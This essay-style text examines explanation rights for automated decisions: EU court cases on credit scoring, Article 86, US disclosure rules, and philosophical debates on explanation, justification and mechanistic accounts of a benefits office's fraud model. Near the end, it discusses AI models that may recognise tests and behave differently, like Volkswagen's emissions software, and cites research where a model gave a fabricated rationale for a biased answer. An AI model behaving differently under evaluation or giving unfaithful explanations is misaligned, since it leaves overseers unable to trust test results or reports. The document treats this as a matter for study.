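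The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would not have had to give one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have given one because banks generally don't have the information.

SCHUFA's defence resembles O'Hara's point that administrators, not models, make decisions. The court accepted that the bank acts on the score but still held the agency responsible for it. Whether anyone has to explain a score's logic therefore depends partly on the score's role in the decision.

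The evidence for the score's role in refusals was fairly crude. Banks almost always refused people with low scores, but they might have refused the same people without the score, so this pattern doesn't measure the score's influence. This evidence may still be good enough for a court, since customers can't run an experiment to test how their bank uses the score.

The benefits office would probably fall outside this rule. Its investigators approved more than half of the applications that the model flagged, so a high score did not reliably lead to refusal. AlgoSoc cites fraud detection in public bodies as a use that the GDPR right often does not cover, because the algorithm only selects people for officials to investigate. It expects Article 86 to be most useful in such cases.

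### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what a company must say once the GDPR right applies. A mobile phone company in Austria refused to sign or renew a €10-a-month contract with a woman the judgment calls CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she was not creditworthy enough.

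The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more. It had told her a score and said that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this information was not enough for her to understand how the agency had reached the score.

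CK then had to get the ruling enforced. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, turned her down, saying the agency had met its obligation, even though the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. She went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert's list included the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different facts would earn the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

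The Vienna court had reason to want the explanation checked. The information CK received showed that she had very good credit, but the real assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

In February 2025 the EU court held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, briefly and in language she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, because she could not be expected to follow either. But the system's complexity did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

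The word "actually" matters most in this case. Even an accurate explanation of the very good score would have been useless to CK if the phone company had received a different result. If there were two results, the agency also had to explain why they differed. The court therefore required more than an account of how a model works in general, and an auditor who had only the formula could not have met that requirement.

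Even so, the judgment mostly concerns the credit agency's calculation. It does not require the phone company to explain why it needed a credit assessment for a €10 contract, or whether anyone there could have overruled it. An explanation could therefore satisfy the judgment and still leave CK's questions about the assessment's role unanswered. If the GDPR right applies, she might not be able to use Article 86 to get those answers, because it applies only "to the extent that" EU law does not provide the right elsewhere. CK could argue that explaining an assessment's logic is different from explaining its role, and that she therefore keeps whatever part of the Article 86 right the GDPR does not cover. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in June 2026 that companies were still waiting for official guidelines on how the two laws fit together.

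### Rules in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of Article 86, but three sets of rules show different ways of handling the use of an output:

| Rule | What the person learns | Does it cover how the output was used? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules on credit refusals | The specific main reasons for the refusal | Only indirectly, through which stage the reasons come from |
| California's regulations on automated decision-making technology | The purpose, the logic and the outcome | Yes |
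| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | The main reasons, and the types and sources of data | Yes, including how far the system contributed |

The credit rules date from the 1970s and apply whether or not a lender uses AI. A lender must give its true reasons for refusing a loan, but they can be very short. It may write "length of residence" without saying how or why that counted against the applicant. Under the official commentary on the rules, when a lender combines a score with human judgement, the reasons must come from the score if the score alone led to the refusal. If the score fell in a middle band and a person then refused the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and that person's judgement. If the benefits applicant had been applying for a loan, her score of 0.62, which sent her file to an investigator, might have fallen in such a middle band. The lender would then have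 to tell her about both her changes of address and the mismatched names, but not how much the score had influenced the investigator.

California's regulations give businesses that already use this technology until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business will have to tell people who ask how it used the output to reach a significant decision about them. However, the regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a reviewer understands the output, considers other information and has the authority to change the result. An investigator like the one in the benefits office would therefore remove the duty to explain, even though his involvement makes the model's role hard for an applicant to work out.

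The 2024 text of Colorado's law comes closest to requiring a measure of influence. After an adverse decision, a deployer would have to disclose how much the system contributed and how. The northern and southern offices could send identical letters about a model's official position, but truthful statements about its contribution would differ greatly. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 before these duties began, so the 2024 text is better evidence of what a law can require than of companies' current obligations in Colorado.

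### What consumer groups and businesses want

BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations in Europe, campaigned for Article 86 and now wants official guidelines on it. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that "meaningful" should mean what the EU court took it to mean in CK's case. It says an explanation should cover the system's purpose, the data it used about the person, any other inputs, and how these led to the result. BEUC wants deployers to provide this without being asked. A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation should have to say why, within a short fixed time.

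BEUC also sees explanations as a way to enforce the rest of the AI Act. A person would first ask the deployer for an explanation and, if it suggested a breach, complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. For this to work, the explanation would have to show her whether anybody had properly overseen the system, or whether the developer had trained it on biased data.

That is a lot to expect from a letter about one case. Amsterdam found the bias in its welfare model only by counting mistakes across groups, and an applicant would need those counts as well as her own result. Oversight is easier to describe to an individual, since an office could tell her how often its investigators overrule a flag. But deployers have little reason to volunteer facts that could support a complaint against them, so BEUC's plan would depend on guidelines that specify what a letter must contain.

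Businesses have two main concerns, cost and secrecy. The 2026 amendment gives cost as a reason for delay. According to its introductory passages, the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late, which made the burden heavier than expected. AlgoSoc worries about misuse of the exemptions in Article 6(3) but accepts that they are essential to spare deployers unnecessary paperwork.

Both credit agencies claimed trade secrecy. Austrian law supported Dun & Bradstreet because, as a rule, it denied people access to their data when access would endanger a business secret. The EU court held that a country cannot settle the matter in advance with such a rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much that person may see. The same applies when an explanation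 would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

This compromise is fair in principle, since competitors need not see the company's formula and the company does not judge its own claim, but it is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the EU court's judgment, which the Vienna court then still had to apply. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long. A duty to explain a model's role should cause fewer such disputes, because an office can describe who saw a score and what they could do about it without revealing a formula.

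### Explaining a role and testing it

Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of the decision about her, including the model's role in it. The deployer does not have to show that the model is fit for that role. It need not show that the model predicts the right thing, that staff catch its mistakes, or that the office would do worse without it.

The AI Act's duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight come closer to such a test. The amendment postponed these duties to December 2027, and officials will do most of the compliance checks, not the person who was refused. Until then, the benefits office could truthfully explain the model's role to an applicant without mentioning that it should have stopped using the model under its own limit.

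## Is an account of a model's role an explanation or a justification?

The benefits office could tell the applicant exactly what its model does to her application and still give her no reason to accept it. An account of the model's role is supposed to give her that reason. Yao calls such an account an explanation, but says that people ask for one when they want to justify using a model. Yao also says that explanations identify causes. But a good reason for using a model doesn't have to be a cause of anything, since the person who chose the model may never have thought of that reason.

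### Telling the two apart

Explaining why the office uses a model means identifying what led the office to use it. We can test an explanation by asking whether the office would have acted differently if that cause had been different. Justifying the use means giving good reasons for it, whether or not anyone acted on them. We can test a justification by asking whether those reasons are true and outweigh the reasons against using the model.

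Suppose an auditor learns that the head of the office chose the model because it cost less than hiring two more investigators, and would have hired them if the budget had been larger. That explains why the office has a model, but it doesn't justify using it. Saving public money can be a good reason, but only if the cheaper option does the job acceptably, and the head never checked whether the model does.

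Suppose a researcher discovers years later that the clerk who used to sort the applications sent people with foreign names to investigators twice as often as others with similar files, and that the model treats the two groups alike. This is a good reason to prefer the model to the clerk, but it can't explain the purchase, because nobody knew about it at the time. If the head had known and had bought the model for that reason, the same fact would have both explained and justified the purchase. Cases like that are probably why people so easily confuse explanation with justification.

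*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes a model used in Chicago to list the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime in a year. The city sought funding for the list on the premise that it would offer these people more social services, but it only targeted them for surveillance. Offering services might have justified making the list, but that purpose neither explained nor justified using it for surveillance alone.

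Vredenburgh (2021) draws this distinction more exactly in *The Right to Explanation*. An intentional explanation gives the reasons that moved someone to act. A causal explanation may cite factors that were nobody's reason for acting, such as an illness that stops someone from collecting a friend at the airport. A normative explanation gives the reasons that count in favour of an action.

Yao could use this vocabulary to reply that a role-explanation does explain something, namely why it is acceptable for the office to use a model. But this reply works only if using the model is acceptable. Nobody can explain why it is acceptable to use a model that the office ought to scrap, just as nobody can explain why the Earth is flat. An office that sets out to write a role-explanation in this sense has already assumed the answer to the applicant's question.

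### Reasons behind the rules

According to Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most research on explainable AI treats explanations as a way for people to judge whether an automated decision is justified. Selbst and Barocas point out that people usually use intuition to get from the explanation to that judgement, often without noticing. They distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules nobody can follow, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules people can follow without seeing why they should hold. Readable models and tools such as SHAP help only with inscrutability.

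Intuition sometimes works very well for judging what a model has learned. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for pneumonia patients associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knew a little medicine could see that something was wrong. Patients with asthma had done better because they monitored their breathing, came to hospital earlier and received faster treatment. But if the model had relied on skin cancer instead, even a specialist might not have known whether this made sense.

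Intuition can also make a false story convincing. In another well-known case, a model distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of photographs. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas remembered this result but disagreed about which animal had been in the snow. Either version would have made sense to them, and they had to look it up to find out which was right.

Some legal scholars would allow only rules that people can make sense of, at least where a model disadvantages a protected group. Selbst and Barocas think this would exclude valid patterns as well as false ones. They propose that developers record the values and constraints behind a project, how these shaped the model, and how the model's output is used in decisions.

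In one hypothetical case, a lender's model uses social media data that predict default for no reason anyone can think of, and the model disadvantages Black applicants. In court, an engineer who had only the model could say little more than that the data help predict default. With good records, she might show that her team had tested the model without the social media data and found that it disadvantaged Black applicants even more. That would explain why the team used the data, but the court would still have to decide whether the reason was good enough to justify using them.

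Selbst and Barocas separate explanation from justification, since they want someone to compare the developers' reasoning with society's priorities in law and policy. They also acknowledge that some models will be hard to judge even with full records. Moreover, people record the reasons they are willing to admit. An engineer who chose the data because they were cheap could run the fairness test afterwards and record it as her reason. The record would then present a justification as an explanation, and a reader would need the dates of the test and the choice to notice.

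Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, begin with what the model is for. They compare explaining a model to explaining a chair, which has three or four legs because its designer wanted it to be stable. Design publicity means publishing the goal, how the developer turned it into something measurable, how well the model achieves it, and proof that the deployer applies the same rules to everyone. For the benefits office, it might look like this:

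| Part | What the office would publish |
|---|---|
| Goal | Stop false claims without delaying money for honest households |
| Measure | A claim counts as false if an investigator would record an irregularity |
| Performance | In checks on random samples, 22% of flagged claims were false, compared with 3% of the others |
| Consistency | Every application goes through the same version, and the office announces any change |

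The public can dispute each line. Loi and colleagues illustrate this with a football stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The developer might treat letting a terrorist in as no worse than turning an innocent fan away. Security experts could object to that choice without understanding how the software compares faces.

Loi and colleagues also want to justify individual decisions, including wrong ones. Borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, they argue that if a model pursues justifiable goals to a justifiable degree, and the deployer uses it consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified. In their example, a hospital uses software to allocate scarce life-saving treatment at random. If the person in charge makes an exception for the head physician's son, the procedure no longer justifies the result.

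This is a reasonable defence of mistakes that nobody could have avoided, but it is too generous to the benefits office. The office has already broken its own limit on how far a flag may raise refusals of honest claims. Even if the increase had been 9 percentage points, which is within the limit, about 140 honest households a year would have lost a grant because of a flag. Some of those mistakes would have taken one phone call to correct. Consistent use of the model doesn't guarantee consistent decisions either, because two investigators can react differently to the same flag. The justification has to cover the whole decision procedure, including how people get mistakes corrected.

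Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, would include more facts in an explanation and have more people assess it. In an invented case, a company rejects a competent candidate, Nora, on a model's recommendation. Her own details are part of the explanation, but so are the people in the training data, the decision to represent her by certain numbers, and the quantity that the model optimises. Each of these involves a value judgement that somebody could challenge, so Kasirzadeh wants ethicists, social scientists and policymakers to assess such explanations, as well as developers and the people affected.

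Suppose the model marked Nora down because she is a woman. Kasirzadeh says that this could be a true and understandable explanation without being a good one, since gender should not have counted. It would be clearer to call it a good explanation that does not justify the decision. Nora needs this explanation to prove discrimination. If people judged explanations by whether the reasons in them were acceptable, a company would have an excuse to withhold the most damaging explanations.

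Kasirzadeh also asks why statistical reasoning should be used at all to make a decision like this. In 2019 a judge in Rhode Island dismissed a speeding charge against a 96-year-old man who had been driving his disabled son, a cancer patient, to the doctor. The judge called him "a good man". Kasirzadeh doubted that a neural network could learn to make such a judgement. That doubt is weaker now that language models can respond sensibly to a story like his. But someone would still have to argue that a model should have the authority to show mercy. The framework has no rule for deciding who prevails when the critics disagree.

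### What do deployers owe the people affected?

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model to rate its schoolteachers. After the city fired some of her colleagues because of their ratings, a maths teacher called Sarah Bax asked how it could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. In asking this, she assumed that nobody can justify using a measure without an explanation of it. Vredenburgh, who tells the story, defends a version of that assumption.

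Vredenburgh argues from people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to have a say in the rules, plan around them and contest mistakes. People especially need these abilities when dealing with unavoidable institutions that hold power over them, such as courts and welfare agencies. Without them, Vredenburgh argues, such institutions are neither fair nor legitimate. Because opaque rules threaten this interest and explanations are necessary to protect it, Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to explanations if the burden of providing them is tolerable.

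Explanations may not be necessary, because evidence of unfairness might be enough. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs that involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. They need to know why an employer thinks a test result matters before they can tell that something is wrong.

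A more serious objection is that a simple explanation may be too vague to help anyone, while one made for each person may cost too much. *The Right to Explanation* answers that institutions should give the general rules and the main reasons for them, and provide free experts to help people use this information. For example, an Australian welfare algorithm assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to many seasonal workers. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without learning the details of how the algorithm had handled their own case.

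Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg object that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to the philosophy research group MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025). The benefits office example partly supports them. An adviser who told the applicant to send in her marriage certificate would help her more than a general account of the model would. But the adviser would need to know the office's rule about mismatched names, so the example mainly counts against badly chosen explanations. Vredenburgh also concedes that an explanation can't overturn a refusal unless there is an appeals process.

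In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) locate the wrong in how a decision-maker treats someone, not only in what that person can find out. Their premises are that decision-makers owe people due consideration, both in handling evidence and in deciding what to do, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. They conclude that such violations are a weighty reason against using opaque systems, but they do not argue for a ban.

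The discussion of evidence in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* covers accuracy, ignoring available evidence, and using morally inadmissible evidence. The benefits office could ignore available evidence by refusing the applicant without looking at a marriage certificate already in her file. Even a perfect explanation of the refusal would not correct that failure.

Critics of transparency requirements often complain of a double standard, since nobody can look inside a clerk's head either. Grant and colleagues devote a section of their paper to this problem. The complaint has less force against duties of consideration than against a demand for readable models, because a clerk who ignored the certificate would also have wronged the applicant. However, the duty to consider her evidence would favour an opaque model over a readable one if the opaque model took account of every relevant document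 and the readable one left out half of them.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* (MINT, in *Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*), Seth Lazar argues that governing power must meet a publicity requirement: the public must be able to know about it and, if necessary, challenge it. He also argues that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. If both claims are right, an agency could treat every applicant well and still fail to meet this requirement of legitimate authority.

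The public may not need to understand a tool to challenge the people who use it. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, based its objection on how few applications were fraudulent, not on the model's calculations. This suggests that facts about a model's use may do much to meet the publicity requirement, though it doesn't refute the requirement. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* argues that counterfactual explanations and transparency both promise to empower people but create problematic relationships of dependence between the public, officials and AI experts. It proposes explanations designed for public scrutiny instead. Free advisers of the kind Vredenburgh wants could create the same dependence if the office employed them, so they would need to be independent of it.

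### Does the word matter?

If accounts of a model's role are justifications, then the complaint that mechanisms fail to explain the role is partly about justification, not explanation. A description of how a model works can't show by itself that using the model is right, but this weakness isn't specific to mechanistic explanations. A complete history of the office that uses the model can't show it either. Someone could know about every meeting, bid and budget behind the purchase without knowing whether the office should have bought the model.

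Whether an office's answer is labelled an explanation or a justification affects how others check it. Yao's defenders might say that the label is unimportant, because people who have to explain themselves are ordinarily expected to give good reasons, and an office that gave both the facts and the reasons would have done everything anyone could ask. But suppose the office says, "We use the model because it treats everyone consistently." If this is about why the head bought the model, an auditor can compare it with the minutes. If it is about the model's merits, the office needs evidence that the model does treat everyone consistently and an argument that consistency is worth the extra delay. An office that doesn't say which it means can switch from one to the other whenever somebody challenges it.

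Part of the original claim is still about explanation in the strict sense. How the office came to use the model and what the model's output does there are matters of fact, and both have causes that somebody could change. The head would have hired investigators if the budget had been larger. In the trial on closed files, flags led investigators to refuse a larger number of honest claims. Nobody could learn either fact from the model's weights, so anyone who wants to explain the purchase or the extra refusals has to study the office. This claim is narrower than Yao's, but it doesn't depend on anyone's view of what is fair.

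A justification needs these facts too. The office can't defend its use of flags without knowing how many honest people they harm. Its motives matter less directly, since a model the head bought because it was cheap could still be good. But an applicant who learned of this motive would have reason to ask whether anyone had looked for harm, and whether the head would give up the savings if the model failed. So when Wang and colleagues ask deployers to justify predictive optimization before using it, they are asking for facts as well as an argument.

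Facts alone can't justify the model's role. In the trial, flags increased refusals of honest claims by more than the office's limit of 10 percentage points, but the trial could not show that a 10-point increase would have been acceptable. The office would have to defend that limit to the people who might lose their rent money.

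## Could a complete account of the mechanism be enough, and is one needed at all?

Suppose researchers could one day describe everything that the benefits office's model computes. Someone could still argue that this would not explain the model's role, using three premises:

1. Two identical models can have different roles.
2. To explain why a model has one role rather than another, we have to cite what makes the difference between them.
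3. What makes the difference, such as who has the authority to refuse, where the threshold is and who may overrule the model, lies outside the model.

If all three are true, an account of the model alone does not explain its role.

Premise 1 is the easiest to defend because it requires only that identical copies of a model can have different roles. Software is easy to copy, and the northern and southern offices used the same model, which changed many more decisions in one office than in the other. The premise is compatible with the fact that models with different roles usually differ internally, since organisations often adapt a model to a particular job.

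A model's workings aren't enough to determine its role without some facts about the office that uses it. They do rule out some roles, since a model with three yes-or-no inputs could never answer applicants' letters. They may also be part of the reason somebody chose the model.

### Widening the mechanism

A defender of mechanistic explanation could reply that this argument defines the mechanism too narrowly, since the clerks, the investigators, the threshold and the appeal panel are also parts of a mechanism that takes in applications and produces payments and refusals. Yao, who separates mechanistic explanations from social ones, concedes in a footnote that there may be social mechanisms. The reply challenges premise 3, because a mechanism that includes the whole office also includes its authority and thresholds.

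Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, count something as relevant to a phenomenon when it is part of the mechanism responsible for it. Craver had earlier proposed identifying such parts by changing the part to see whether the whole behaves differently, and changing what the whole is doing to see whether the part responds. Critics dispute some of the theory behind this test, but it sensibly counts the office's investigators, and not its carpet, as part of the mechanism. If the investigators start phoning applicants, the office will refuse fewer of them, and if a thousand extra applications arrive, the investigators will have less time for each.

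A mechanistic explanation could cover what a model does in an organisation, but only if it includes facts about staff and rules that an account of the model alone lacks. Shapley values and circuits don't supply those facts, so somebody has to study the office to get them.

Even the larger account leaves out how the model got its role. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, distinguish explaining something by its causal history from explaining it by its parts. For example, we can legitimately explain how a kidney regulates the concentration of the blood either by describing how kidneys evolved and develop or by describing what its parts are doing now. The tight budget that led the head of the office to buy the model is part of the history of its role, and a description of how the office works today need not include it.

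Permissions are harder to fit into a description of the larger mechanism. Suppose investigators refuse applications because of a flag, even though the rules forbid it. The description can include the rule, the habit, and what happens to investigators who get caught, but it can't establish whether the office should enforce the rule or change it.

### Agents that contain a description of their role

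The agent that reads files and pays or refuses grants on its own creates a different problem for premise 3. Its developer could describe its role in its instructions, or train it on those descriptions until it behaves as described. Part of the role would then be inside the model, where interpretability researchers might find it. Premise 1 also becomes harder to apply, because two copies of an agent with different instructions perform different internal computations.

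The objection is partly right. If the agent passes every eviction case to a person, the reason may be a sentence in its instructions. Researchers could test this by deleting the sentence, or suppressing whatever represents it inside the network, and seeing whether the behaviour stops. With the older model, they would have had to look for the reason in the office's rules.

But representing a role is different from having the authority to fill it. Suppose the instructions allow the agent to refuse grants of up to £1,000. On Monday the head of the office withdraws that authority, but nobody updates the instructions. The model is the same on Tuesday, but it is now refusing applications without authority. A clerk who has not yet opened her dismissal letter is in a similar position, since believing she still works there doesn't give her the job.

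In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal decided who was responsible for a chatbot's error without an account of how the chatbot worked. It ordered the airline to compensate a customer after the chatbot on the airline's website misinformed him about refunds. The airline had not authorised the chatbot to change its refund policy, but the tribunal held it responsible for all the information on its website.

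Yao suggests that developers might eventually give models an awareness of their own internal processes, an idea that comes from the philosopher Rosenberg's distinction between conforming to rules and being aware of them. Yao's example of a step in this direction is MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned the rules of its environment as well as how to act in it. Yao admits that it is unclear what such awareness would be. A model that had it might describe its own computations accurately, but someone would still have to tell it what the head of the office had decided on Monday.

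What the agent represents does affect whether it is fit for its role, because an agent with a wrong description of its limits is likely to exceed them. To notice such an error, an auditor would need to compare the limits represented in the agent with those the office has authorised.

### Where does the context stop?

One objection to premise 2 is that it requires us to cite whatever makes the difference and seems to set no limit. The office's threshold depends on how many investigators it has, which depends on its budget, which depends on the city council, which depends on the voters. If an explanation of the model's role had to include all this, nobody could finish one.

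Craver and David Kaplan answered a similar worry about mechanistic explanations in general. They tie completeness to a question of the form "why P rather than P*?", so that an explanation needs only the factors that make a difference between those two outcomes. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations*, describe a four-step procedure for finding these factors. Suppose an applicant asks why a flag sends her file to an investigator rather than refusing her outright. The steps would be:

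1. Describe the actual arrangement, in which an investigator reads each flagged file and either approves or refuses it.
2. Describe the arrangements in which a flag would mean refusal. The software might send the letter itself, for example, or a clerk might have to sign whatever it produces.
3. Pick the arrangement from step 2 that is most like the actual one.
4. List the differences between those two, and keep only the ones that separate the actual arrangement from every arrangement in step 2.

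The two arrangements differ in whether somebody at the office may approve a flagged application before a refusal goes out. Neither the voters nor the model's weights explain this difference, because the same council could have paid for either arrangement and the weights could be the same in both.

Krickel and colleagues use the procedure to show that a complete explanation can leave out a great deal. Their main example is why some people with Alzheimer's disease have cognitive deficits and others do not. The proposed answer is that the most connected brain regions are more badly damaged in people with deficits. A list of every connection in every patient's brain would be much longer but add nothing relevant.

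The same test shows when the model's workings belong in an explanation of its role. If the applicant asks why the office uses this model rather than a rival company's, the answer may be that this one caught more false claims in a trial, a result that depends partly on how the two models work. If she asks why the office uses a model rather than more investigators, the answer is the budget. Premise 3 can therefore be false when we compare two models for the same role, though it is true when only the role differs.

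Krickel and colleagues describe their procedure as an ideal and say that real research is messier. Nobody could list every possible arrangement in step 2. Several causes in a chain may also pass the test, in which case we need some way to choose among them. Yao mentions Woodward's preference for causes that keep having their effect across a wide range of background conditions. For example, the investigator's power to approve would matter under almost any council, whereas an election result affects the office only if many other conditions hold.

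Someone also has to choose what to compare the model with. The office might explain why it uses a model rather than paying every claim without checks, but that comparison would make almost any model look sensible. An applicant is more likely to want a comparison with a person reading her file. The boundary objection fails once the question is fixed, but people can still disagree about which question the office should answer.

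### The case against needing the mechanism

Even philosophers who specialise in mechanisms accept that some explanations don't need to describe one. In an example from Siegel and Craver, Anna's balloon pops because she heated it with a hair dryer. The gas law, which relates temperature, pressure and volume, is enough to explain this without mentioning molecules. An explanation would need them only if someone asked why gases expand when heated. Other writers go further and doubt that people who rely on a model need to understand its mechanism.

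The philosopher Alex London made this case for medicine in 2019. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the causes involved, but doctors often can't say why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped another trial early, in people at high risk of lung cancer, because those who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were getting more cancer than those who did not.

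London concludes that where causes are this poorly understood, tested accuracy should count for more than explanation. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it, some patients will receive a wrong diagnosis as a result. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for those errors. He says hospitals should use each model only for tasks on which it has passed tests, compare it with ordinary care in trials, and keep auditing it afterwards.

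Maya Krishnan questions whether the demand for interpretability makes sense. According to Pedeferri's summary, *Against Interpretability* (2021), she thinks the word is too unclear to be much use, because it could refer to understanding a model's prediction, its inner workings or the reasons that justify its output. (Zerilli applies the word only to explanations, while other researchers also apply it to systems.) Krishnan adds that the causes of an output are not its justification. Describing the paths through a neural network doesn't give reasons for its output, just as describing a person's neurons doesn't give that person's reasons. Finally, people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fairness and reliability, and there may be better ways to achieve them.

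Krishnan's point about causes and justification fits with the argument against relying on the mechanism alone. Her last point implies that whether a mechanism is needed is an empirical question, because the answer depends on whether the other ways of checking a model work. She does not claim to make a decisive case for giving up the concept.

Scott Robbins argues that we should ask for an explanation of the decision, not of the person or system that makes it. On this view, the need for an explanation depends on what people do with an output and whom it could harm. Nobody needs an explanation of how a model sorts the post, but a household refused a grant it needed for rent deserves an explanation, whether software or a clerk made the decision.

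Robbins also argues that explaining a model helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable, and that if we know that, we can write ordinary rules instead of using machine learning. This assumes that we know either all of the acceptable considerations or none. The head of the benefits office may be sure that nationality must not count against an applicant but not know how much an undeclared bank account should. She could use machine learning to set the weights and still want to check the resulting model for signs that it counts nationality against applicants.

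In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) present their view as a way to do what Robbins suggests. They argue that people can trust a model they do not understand as long as it is reliable and its use is justifiable. Researchers still don't fully understand how paracetamol works, but patients trust it, mainly because of clinical trials and the institutions that supervise them. An explanation can also fail to answer the question that matters. If a model predicts when a patient will die, knowing how it made the prediction does not settle whether a doctor should tell the patient.

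To show that understanding does not guarantee trust either, Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent program for allocating donated organs. It weighs all the right factors, but it also reduces the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood this program would trust it less, but the example also counts against relying on results alone. Because few patients drive red sports cars, the program could do well in an overall test, yet somebody who read its rules would find the fault in minutes.

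### When a good record misleads

A good record is evidence of how a model performs under the conditions in which it was tested, and the model can fail when those conditions change. The pneumonia model, for example, rated patients with asthma as low-risk. London points out that this was correct for patients who received the usual care, which was intensive for people with asthma, but would be wrong if a hospital used the model to decide who needed that care. He recommends using the model only for the task on which it passed its tests. This is good advice, but somebody has to notice that the task has changed. In this case, it helped that the researchers could see what the model had learned about asthma.

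Sullivan takes a view between these positions, arguing that opacity comes largely from weak evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about, and much less from ignorance of its inner details. On her view, people need to know the broad features the model relies on and what outside evidence supports them. The benefits office would need to know that the model counts changes of address, and have some evidence that frequent movers make more false claims. If a flood then forced two thousand families out of their homes, anyone who knew about the address input could predict many wrong flags and switch the model off in time, while an office that relied on the model's past accuracy would learn of the problem from the appeals.

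A record may be too short to contain a rare failure. If each case has the same chance p of a serious failure, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A run of 3,000 cases without a failure is therefore good evidence only that failures are rarer than about one in 1,000. To show that they are rarer than one in 100,000, the benefits office would need 300,000 cases without a failure, which would take thirty years at 10,000 applications a year. For the three-fact model, by contrast, the table of all eight kinds of applicant rules out a surprising score immediately, provided the software follows it.

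Systems that behave differently when tested are the hardest to judge by their record. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced the cars' emissions during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would only have made their record look better. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions on the road. A better test was therefore enough to expose the problem, but only because the software did not detect it.

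Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. An AI model could learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it. Auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 found internal signs that it was treating a situation as a test, though this doesn't prove that it would have acted differently otherwise. If a model can recognise tests, good results may show only how it behaves when it recognises one. Evidence from inside the model can help testers find out whether this is so, but that evidence is still incomplete for large models, so they also need to make their tests harder to recognise.

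### Do we ask less of people?

Hospitals appoint surgeons on their qualifications and record, without examining how their brains work. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that many people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. People justify their actions by citing beliefs, aims and reasons, and Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of automated decisions should generally take a similar form instead of describing the software's architecture.

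Halina (2023), in *Intentional and mechanistic explanation in the context of AI*, discusses how to explain AI that replaces human decision-makers. She argues that understanding a system's inner workings is useful in many cases where people want a scientific explanation, but that neither intentional nor mechanistic explanation suits every case.

There is good evidence that human explanations are less transparent than they seem. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites research in which experts make effective decisions and rationalise them afterwards. It asks why we accept these rationalisations from experts but doubt similar explanations of AI. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, reply that explanations in science and policy are meant to let other people assess a claim, find where they disagree and build on it, and do not have to report anyone's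 thought process. They suggest having several differently built models debate a question and using the transcript as the explanation.

This is convincing when other people can check the stated reasons. The applicant can prove that the two names on her documents are both hers, whatever the investigator's actual reason for refusing her. It is less convincing when the hidden cause is what makes the decision wrong. If a company rejects a woman because of her gender and cites her lack of experience, her colleagues could confirm that she lacks experience without discovering the discrimination. Singer and Garzino Demo mention research by Turpin and colleagues in which a language model whose input biased it towards a wrong answer often gave a plausible but made-up argument for that answer. People do this too, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond their explanations.

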